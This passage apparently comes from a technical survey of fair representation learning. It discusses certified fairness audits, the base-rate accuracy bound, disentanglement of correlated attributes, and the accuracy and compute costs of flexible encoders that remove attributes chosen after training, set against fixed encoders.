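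Luo and colleagues report that FARE's certificates were often several times larger than the target ε, and that FRG tended to predict better than FARE, especially when ε was small. Part of FRG's advantage comes from its weaker guarantee, because a trained network may miss a pattern that FARE's calculation would include.

This seems to have happened on Adult, judging by the sample size. The held-out data contain about 2,460 people, of whom about 820 are women. With δ at 0.01, an adversary that answered "woman" half of the time would have a margin of error of about 0.06. That is larger than the ε of 0.035 used in one experiment, yet FRG returned an encoder in every run at some settings. The adversary must therefore have given nearly everyone a similar answer, unless the test reused people in many pairs. Adversaries trained in the ordinary way tend to do this when one group is much larger, as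 in the cross-entropy example in the section on LAFTR. A vendor who chose a different cutoff might find a larger gap.

In the most accurate of those runs, the average AUC was only 0.59, so a strict limit can leave little to predict with.

Luo and colleagues also tried a version that limits the mutual information instead of using an adversary. With ε at 0.2, it kept the measured gap near zero but predicted poorly. They concluded that the bound is too loose to be practical.

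### How many audits do k attributes need?

Both methods fix the sensitive attribute before training, and neither paper certifies an encoder that lets users choose what to remove. But the final test in each method works on any finished encoder of the right type, so an owner can test for an attribute chosen later if they have labels for it on a fresh sample. The encoder may do poorly on this test, since FARE's tree mixes only the groups it was trained to mix.

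An encoder with k removable attributes can produce 2^k − 1 versions of a representation with at least one attribute removed. The number of audits needed depends on how removal works and on whether the owner wants to protect subgroups.

With FFVAE, the owner removes an attribute by deleting its coordinates from the representation. Deleting the coordinates for sex after those for race cannot increase the largest gap for race that any classifier could have. An audit of the version without race therefore covers race in every version that removes it, so five attributes need five audits.

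This shortcut doesn't work with separate modules, because adding a second module can undo what the first one did. The owner has to check each removed attribute in every version, which takes k·2^(k−1) audits, or 80 for five attributes and 5,120 for ten.

Protecting subgroups requires a joint audit of every version, even with deletion, because the matching bit from the first section would pass a separate audit for each attribute. That makes 31 joint audits for five attributes and 1,023 for ten. A version that removes t yes-or-no attributes has 2^t subgroups, and the audit has to compare every pair. Over all versions, k attributes require (5^k − 3^k)/2 comparisons, or 1,441 for five attributes.

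The owner also has to divide the allowed chance of error among the audits. FARE does this when there are more than two groups, and FRG does it when it tests equalized odds, which needs one test for each outcome. Dividing 5% among 1,023 audits makes a typical margin of error only about 2.1 times as wide. Small subgroups widen it much more. With 10,000 people in two equal groups, and an adversary that gives each answer half the time, the margin for a single comparison is about 0.02. With 32 equal subgroups and 1,441 comparisons, it is about 0.17 for the smallest subgroups, and reducing that to 0.02 would take about 70 times as many people.

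## What does flexibility cost in accuracy?

A hospital that removes race from a flexible encoder's vectors may predict a diagnosis less accurately than before, for two reasons. The first is the fairness requirement. Hiding race also hides whatever the diagnosis shares with race, so even an encoder built only to remove race would lose that accuracy. The second is flexibility. The encoder must also let users remove age, sex, or all three attributes, which can make its race-free vectors worse for predicting the diagnosis than those of the specialized encoder.

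### The base-rate bound

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove a lower limit on the price of fairness. If p₀ and p₁ are the base rates of the two groups, the groups' error rates for any yes-or-no prediction satisfy

Err₀ + Err₁ ≥ |p₀ − p₁| − ΔDP.

A group's approval rate can differ from its base rate only because of errors. Each wrong approval raises the approval rate and each wrong refusal lowers it, so the distance between the approval rate r and the base rate p is at most the group's error rate. Going from p₀ to p₁ by way of the two approval rates gives

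|p₀ − p₁| ≤ |p₀ − r₀| + |r₀ − r₁| + |r₁ − p₁| ≤ Err₀ + ΔDP + Err₁.

Suppose a lender has 100 applicants from each of two groups, and 20 in one group and 50 in the other will repay. Even if the lender knows exactly who will repay, approving equally many people in both groups leads to at least 30 wrong decisions. With base rates of 0.2 and 0.5, full parity therefore forces the two groups' error rates to add up to at least 0.3.

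| Approved in each group | Wrong approvals in group 0 | Wrong refusals in group 1 | Sum of error rates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 0 | 30 | 0.30 |
| 35 | 15 | 15 | 0.30 |
| 50 | 30 | 0 | 0.30 |

The lender can choose which group bears the errors but can't reduce the sum of the groups' error rates. At least one group must have an error rate of 0.15 or more.

Overall accuracy can be high even when many decisions about a small group are wrong. If group 1 makes up 10% of applicants, a lender who approves 20% of each group judges 97% of all applicants correctly but refuses 60% of the good applicants in group 1.

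The bound also holds for a whole representation if ΔDP is replaced by the score of LAFTR's best adversary. If that score is 0.1 and an outcome has base rates of 0.2 and 0.5 in the two groups, any vendor who predicts the outcome from the representation will have error rates for the two groups that add up to at least 0.2.

### When does the cost vanish?

The bound is zero when the base rates are equal, or when the owner tolerates a ΔDP at least as large as their difference. A perfect predictor then stays within the tolerated ΔDP, but an imperfect one may not. Suppose each of two groups has 100 people, 50 of whom will repay a loan, and the lender can identify them exactly in group 1 from its records. In group 0, the records flag 60 people as promising, of whom 42 will repay, while 8 of the other 40 will. The most accurate rule approves 60 people in group 0 and 50 in group 1. The most accurate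 way to equalize the approval rates is to refuse 10 of the 60 flagged people at random, which adds 4 errors on average.

Shi and colleagues describe another case in which flexibility doesn't reduce accuracy. If the directions that predict the outcome are at right angles to those that predict the attribute, the owner can delete the attribute's directions without losing information about the outcome. But deletion doesn't guarantee parity, as the earlier example of four people with two coordinates shows.

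Zhao and Gordon tested the bound on Adult, where 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women have high incomes. They trained one network without an adversary and several with adversaries of increasing weight.

| Adversary's weight | Overall error | Sum of error rates | ΔDP | Smallest sum the bound allows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No adversary | 0.157 | 0.275 | 0.189 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 0.162 | 0.286 | 0.113 | 0.084 |
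| 5 | 0.166 | 0.295 | 0.032 | 0.165 |
| 50 | 0.201 | 0.360 | 0.028 | 0.169 |

The results are consistent with the theorem, but the theorem doesn't explain them. Without an adversary, the error rates added up to 0.275, more than the 0.197 that full parity requires. Raising the adversary's weight to 5 removed most of the gap and added only 0.9 percentage points to the overall error. Raising it to 50 added another 3.5 points and barely changed the gap, so the adversary probably removed useful information that had little to do with gender. An owner who reports only the last row would greatly overstate how much accuracy is lost by making the representation fair.

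### Errors measured against biased labels

The base rates in the bound come from recorded outcomes, which may be wrong. Suppose 50 of 100 employees in each group do their job well, but biased managers give good ratings to all 50 in group 1 and only 20 in group 0. The recorded base rates are then 0.2 for group 0 and 0.5 for group 1. A classifier that identifies the good employees perfectly approves 50 people in each group, so there is no gap in approval rates. Measured against the ratings, however, it makes 30 errors in group 0, and this loss of 0.3 comes entirely from the biased labels.

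*Don't Throw it Away!* (2022) compared a fair decision method with an unfair one on synthetic data, for which the true outcomes are known. The fair method scored worse when measured against the biased labels. Measured against the true outcomes, the two did about equally well, and the fair method discriminated much less. It still fell short of the best possible fair policy.

With real data, an owner usually can't run this check because nobody has recorded the true outcomes. The measured loss of accuracy overstates the true loss from fairness when the labels are biased against one group, but it may be correct when base rates really do differ.

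### Why correlated attributes can't be fully separated

A flexible encoder such as FFVAE aims to give each attribute its own coordinate and to make the coordinates independent. When the attributes are correlated, it can't fully do both. Funke, Vicol and colleagues (2021), in *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts*, prove that if two attributes a₁ and a₂ are dependent and their coordinates b₁ and b₂ are independent, at least one coordinate must leave some uncertainty about its attribute. A short argument also shows how much uncertainty the two must leave between them:

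H(a₁ | b₁) + H(a₂ | b₂) ≥ I(a₁; a₂).

The proof applies the same step twice:

I(a₁; a₂) ≤ I(a₁, b₁; a₂) = I(b₁; a₂) + I(a₁; a₂ | b₁) ≤ I(b₁; a₂) + H(a₁ | b₁)

I(b₁; a₂) ≤ I(b₁; a₂, b₂) = I(b₁; b₂) + I(b₁; a₂ | b₂) ≤ 0 + H(a₂ | b₂).

In the first line, adding b₁ can't reduce the information about a₂, and once b₁ is known, a₁ can add no more than its own remaining uncertainty. The second line repeats this argument for b₂ and a₂, and I(b₁; b₂) is zero because the coordinates are independent. Substituting the second line into the first gives the bound. If the coordinates are only nearly independent, the total remaining uncertainty can be smaller than I(a₁; a₂) by at most I(b₁; b₂).

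Suppose each of two attributes divides the population in half, and they agree for 80% of people. Then

I(a₁; a₂) = 1 + 0.8·log₂ 0.8 + 0.2·log₂ 0.2 = 0.278 bits,

or 0.193 in natural logarithms. The two coordinates must leave at least this much uncertainty in total.

The actual loss is larger, as the base-rate bound shows. If a₁ is the group and a₂ is the outcome, the base rates are 80% and 20%. If b₁ copies a₁ exactly and b₂ is independent of it, the two groups' error rates when predicting a₂ from b₂ must add up to at least 0.6, so the predictions are right for at most 70% of people. Guessing is right for 50%.

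An encoder can also divide the errors between the coordinates. Among 400 people, 320 have matching attributes. If the encoder reports one of the two attributes wrongly for 120 of these 320, spreading the errors evenly across both attributes and both of their values, all four combinations of b₁ and b₂ become equally common. The coordinates are then independent, and each is right for 85% of the 400 people.

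The table compares three ways of encoding the two attributes, assuming that the rest of the vector contains no information about either. Each gap is the largest ΔDP a vendor could produce after the owner deletes the attribute's coordinate.

| | Accuracy of b₁ | Accuracy of b₂ | Gap for a₁ after deleting b₁ | Gap for a₂ after deleting b₂ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact copies, not independent | 100% | 100% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
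| b₁ exact, b₂ independent of it | 100% | 70% | 0 | 0.60 |
| Errors divided equally | 85% | 85% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The code in the second row is best for a user who wants to remove a₁ and predict a₂, and its mirror image is best for a user who wants the opposite. An owner can satisfy both users by training two fixed encoders. A single code that treats the two attributes alike, as in the third row, gives both users a gap of 0.30. Its predictions are as accurate as the base-rate bound allows at that gap, since the two error rates of 0.15 add up to 0.6 − 0.3. The users haven't lost accuracy for a given level of fairness, but they can no longer reach parity by deleting one coordinate. A user who deletes nothing also loses accuracy, because the owner has deliberately put errors into the attributes.

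### Does conditional independence solve the problem?

Funke and colleagues propose the weaker requirement that the coordinates be independent among people who share a value of an attribute. This allows only the dependence that comes from the attributes themselves. They train for it by shuffling coordinates as FFVAE does, but only among people with the same value.

In a small linear example with two attributes correlated at 0.8, ordinary regression explained 91.9% of the variation in the attributes. Requiring full independence lowered this to 69.8%, while requiring conditional independence lowered it to 90.9%.

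They also trained encoders on CelebA photographs selected so that most men smile and most women don't. The table shows each method's error rate on new photographs with the same correlation.

| | Non-smiling women (common) | Smiling men (common) | Smiling women (rare) | Non-smiling men (rare) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No independence requirement | 4% | 5% | 33% | 49% |
| Full independence | 24% | 28% | 11% | 26% |
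| Conditional independence | 9% | 9% | 19% | 25% |

Full independence made errors on the common combinations about six times as frequent. Conditional independence avoided most of that increase and still halved the errors on non-smiling men.

This helps a user who wants accurate attributes, but not one who wants to delete an attribute. Exact copies of two correlated attributes satisfy conditional independence, yet in the table of codes they leave a gap of 0.60 after deletion. To reach parity for one attribute, the user would have to delete the coordinates of every attribute correlated with it.

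*Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2024) also defines disentanglement in a way that stays valid when factors are dependent. Under this definition, each part of the code must be sufficient, holding all the information about its factor, and minimal, holding no more than it needs. Such a code can be useful for interpretation, but deleting parts of it can still be unsafe.

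### Disentanglement learned from correlated data

Correlated data pose a further difficulty for encoders trained without attribute labels. In *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) trained 4,260 models on images with deliberately correlated pairs of factors. In one dataset, larger objects tended to appear at larger viewing angles.

When size and angle were strongly correlated, the models typically didn't store them separately. One coordinate recorded the two increasing together, and another recorded small deviations from that pattern. Träuble and colleagues explain that training favors this because the usual prior treats coordinates as independent. Under that prior, a model with separate coordinates for size and angle would assign probability to combinations that never occur in the data, so it would fit less well than a model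 that mixes the two.

They used an entanglement score to measure how hard it is to separate two factors, where a lower score is better. They then tried to repair the trained encoders with a few labels. To do this, they found the two coordinates that hold the correlated factors, fit a linear regression to predict the factors from them, and replaced the coordinates with the predictions.

| Correlation of size and angle | Before repair | With 100 labels | With 10,000 labels | Typical uncorrelated pair, before repair |
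| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Medium | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

Using 100 labels, less than 0.02% of those available, worked almost as well as using 10,000. The repair fails when the correlated factors are spread over more than two coordinates, or when a factor has no natural order, as with color, although a small neural network can do better than linear regression in these cases. The problem was also much milder in the other two image collections with reported scores. At the strongest correlation, their scores were 0.17 and 0.20, compared with 0.13 and 0.16 for uncorrelated pairs.

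Stronger correlation between two factors also made predictions of one less fair with respect to the other. Training on pairs of images that differ in only one factor greatly reduced this unfairness and sometimes eliminated it. Such pairs are easy to collect from video of a robot arm, but Träuble and colleagues note that it may be impossible to change a person's race or sex to produce one.

The label repair also has a limit that the scores don't measure. It makes each coordinate a better copy of one factor, but copies of correlated factors are also correlated. If an owner repairs a code and then deletes the size coordinate, the angle coordinate should still contain some information about size.

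*Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) rewards codes whose parts can be recombined into valid images, rather than requiring independence. When one to three pairs of factors were correlated, a standard disentanglement score fell from 0.84 to about 0.80, which is less than the variation between runs. The correlation is listed as σ = 0.1. If this is the scale that Träuble and colleagues use, where a lower σ means a stronger correlation, the test was harder than any of theirs. The experiment did not measure fairness.

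### Flexible encoders against fixed ones

To measure how much flexibility reduces accuracy, one would train a flexible encoder and a fixed encoder with the same data, network and tuning effort, then compare their accuracy when both remove the same attribute. Creager and colleagues instead compared FFVAE with other autoencoders and an ordinary classifier, none of which had been trained to remove one chosen attribute.

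In the 2025 and 2026 papers that compare FFVAE with single-attribute encoders, FFVAE is about 3 to 9 percentage points less accurate. But the encoders that beat it were also trained on the outcome, so the gap combines the accuracy lost by leaving the sensitive attribute open with the accuracy lost by leaving the task open.

One could separate the two with the family of objectives in Machado de Freitas and Geiger (2022), in *FUNCK*. In the notation used here, they minimize

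I(Z; A) − γ·I(Z; X | A) − β·I(Z; Y | A).

The first term measures what the representation reveals about the sensitive attribute, the second rewards information about the record, and the third rewards information about the outcome. Setting β to zero gives an encoder for an unknown task. Comparing it with an encoder that has a positive β and the same fixed attribute would show how much accuracy is lost by leaving the task open. Machado de Freitas and Geiger trained more than 6,000 models on four tables of personal data. They also tried smaller datasets, such as German Credit (1,000 people), but couldn't learn useful representations from them.

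The closest tests of choosing sensitive attributes after training use a separate module for each attribute. Bose and Hamilton's filters removed more sensitive information than single-attribute encoders on one dataset and less on another. On BERT-Base, two separately trained ModDiffy modules removed somewhat less than one module trained on both attributes. The loss from flexibility was therefore small in these tests, but each covers only a few attributes and datasets.

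Leaving the strength of removal open seems to cost very little. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *You Only Debias Once*, train a single classifier, YODO, with two sets of weights, ω₁ for accuracy and ω₂ for fairness. The user picks a number α between 0 and 1 and runs the network with the weights

θ = (1 − α)·ω₁ + α·ω₂.

Each training batch uses a random α and minimizes the prediction loss plus α times ΔDP, so training gives each point on the line between the two sets its own balance of accuracy and fairness. Han and colleagues want this balance to be adjustable because the right one depends on the use. In cancer prediction, for example, a fairness constraint that leads to missed diagnoses could be fatal.

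The YODO paper compares its network with 20 others, each trained for one fixed balance between accuracy and fairness, on four tables of census data and on CelebA. In most of the plots, YODO's Pareto front coincided with theirs. However, YODO fixes the outcome and the sensitive attribute before training, so these results don't show that an encoder can leave the choice of attribute until later with as little loss of accuracy. That is probably harder, because removing different correlated attributes involves conflicting goals, which adjusting the strength of debiasing for a single attribute does not.

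### How a sweep can flatter a method

Most of these comparisons use Pareto fronts, which keep only the best models from a sweep over many settings and so favor lucky runs. Suppose every run has a true accuracy of 80% and the test set has 1,000 people. Measured accuracy then has a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points. If the errors of different runs were independent, the best of 20 runs would on average appear 2.4 points better than it is, and the best of 100 would appear 3.2 points better. Runs tested on the same people share some of their error, so the real effect is smaller, but it can still exceed the differences between methods.

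FFVAE has two weights to tune, while β-VAE has one. If researchers try ten values of each weight, they test 100 settings of FFVAE and 10 of β-VAE, which gives FFVAE more chances to score well.

Flexible encoders have a more serious problem. Creager and colleagues plot a separate accuracy-fairness front for each attribute and each subgroup, and the best models for different attributes need not come from the same trained encoder. One setting may be good for removing shape and another for removing size, so an owner who releases a single encoder may not get either result. The fronts therefore don't test the method's main promise, that one encoder will work for whichever attributes are chosen after training. A fair test would choose one encoder using validation data, remove every combination of attributes from it, and report all the results on new people.

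Gupta and colleagues train five classifiers on each representation and report their average accuracy and largest ΔDP, so one classifier with an unusually small ΔDP can't make a representation look fair.

In *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees*, Taufiq, Ton and Liu (2024) evaluated one trained model on two samples of COMPAS. At accuracies between 62% and 66%, its fairness gap was clearly larger on one sample than on the other. A reader who thought the two results came from different methods would have concluded that one method was better. COMPAS has data on about 6,000 people. With a test sample of 600, the 95% margin of error from Hoeffding's inequality is about 5.5 percentage points in either direction for accuracy alone.

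### Estimating the best attainable trade-off

A method's distance from the best attainable result is more informative than its lead over competitors. Taufiq and colleagues estimate the smallest fairness gap that any model of a given type can reach at each level of accuracy. They train one network on many values of the fairness weight λ, which it takes as an extra input. The user then varies λ to trace the whole curve of fairness gap against accuracy.

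Held-out data give a lower limit for the network's accuracy and an upper limit for its gap. Even if the network is badly trained, it proves that a gap no larger than the upper limit is attainable at that accuracy. Any method with a larger gap at that accuracy is therefore suboptimal.

The other side of the interval is less certain because there may be a better model that nobody has trained. Taufiq and colleagues train two more models separately and widen the interval if either beats the network. This changed only 2 of 12 curves, but a better model could still exist.

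The table shows how often the results of several methods were clearly suboptimal, across four datasets and three fairness criteria.

| Method | Models trained per experiment | Clearly suboptimal results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial training | 40 | 45% |
| Adjusting a finished classifier | 1, then 40 adjustments | 35% |
| Training under fairness constraints | 40 | 21% |
| Separate models, one for each λ | 40 | 2% |
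| One network with λ as an input | 1 | 0% |

The last row is weak evidence because the intervals come from that same network. The separately trained models are better evidence, and they rarely fell outside the intervals or beat them. Adversarial training did badly, and many fair representation encoders use it. If a flexible adversarial encoder falls short of the attainable limit, the cause may therefore be the adversarial training rather than the flexibility.

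*Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs and How to Find Them* (2024) distinguishes two limits, which the survey *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) calls the data-space and label-space trade-offs. The data-space limit is the best result attainable from the available data, and the label-space limit is the best attainable without that restriction. The base-rate bound is a label-space limit, since it depends only on the outcomes and the groups. If a model is far from the data-space limit, better training can help. If it has reached that limit but is far from the label-space limit, the owner needs better data.

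The 2024 study estimated these limits for several image tasks and found that more than 1,000 pretrained image models were far from the best attainable combinations of accuracy and fairness. Concept erasure often starts from encoders like these, so if an owner finds a loss of accuracy after erasure, it helps to know how far the encoder was from the limit beforehand.

### Training and storage

Flexibility saves a lot of computing when users ask for many different versions. Taufiq and colleagues trained their single network in about 105 minutes, compared with about 67 hours for 40 separate models.

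YODO took 36% longer to train than one fixed network on average, and it needs twice the memory. On one census dataset, YODO trained in 4.25 seconds and a fixed network in 3.53 seconds, so a hundred fixed networks would take about 353 seconds. Han and colleagues' text gives 3.53 seconds for YODO and 425 seconds for the hundred networks, but their table of running times shows that they swapped the two figures.

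Training one flexible encoder should save time and storage compared with training a separate fixed encoder for each subset of sensitive attributes, because the number of subsets grows so quickly. If a fixed encoder takes 100 minutes to train, the 31 encoders for five attributes take about 52 hours, and the 1,023 encoders for ten attributes take 71 days. A model the size of BERT-Base needs about 440 megabytes at four bytes per weight, so 31 copies need about 14 gigabytes and 1,023 copies need about 450 gigabytes. Tuning multiplies the training time in both approaches, since each fixed encoder needs its own search for good settings, and a flexible encoder needs settings that work for every subset.

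A flexible encoder doesn't always take less compute to train. With conditional independence, for example, the compute needed for shuffling grows with the number of attributes and the number of values each can take, while for full independence it stays constant. After the encoder is trained, vendors still have to train a classifier for every version they use, and the owner still has to audit the versions it releases.

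An owner who expects only three requests can train a fixed encoder for each with little extra effort and avoid the accuracy loss that comes with flexibility. With dozens of possible requests, training separate encoders becomes impractical, and the owner has to accept whatever accuracy the flexible encoder loses.
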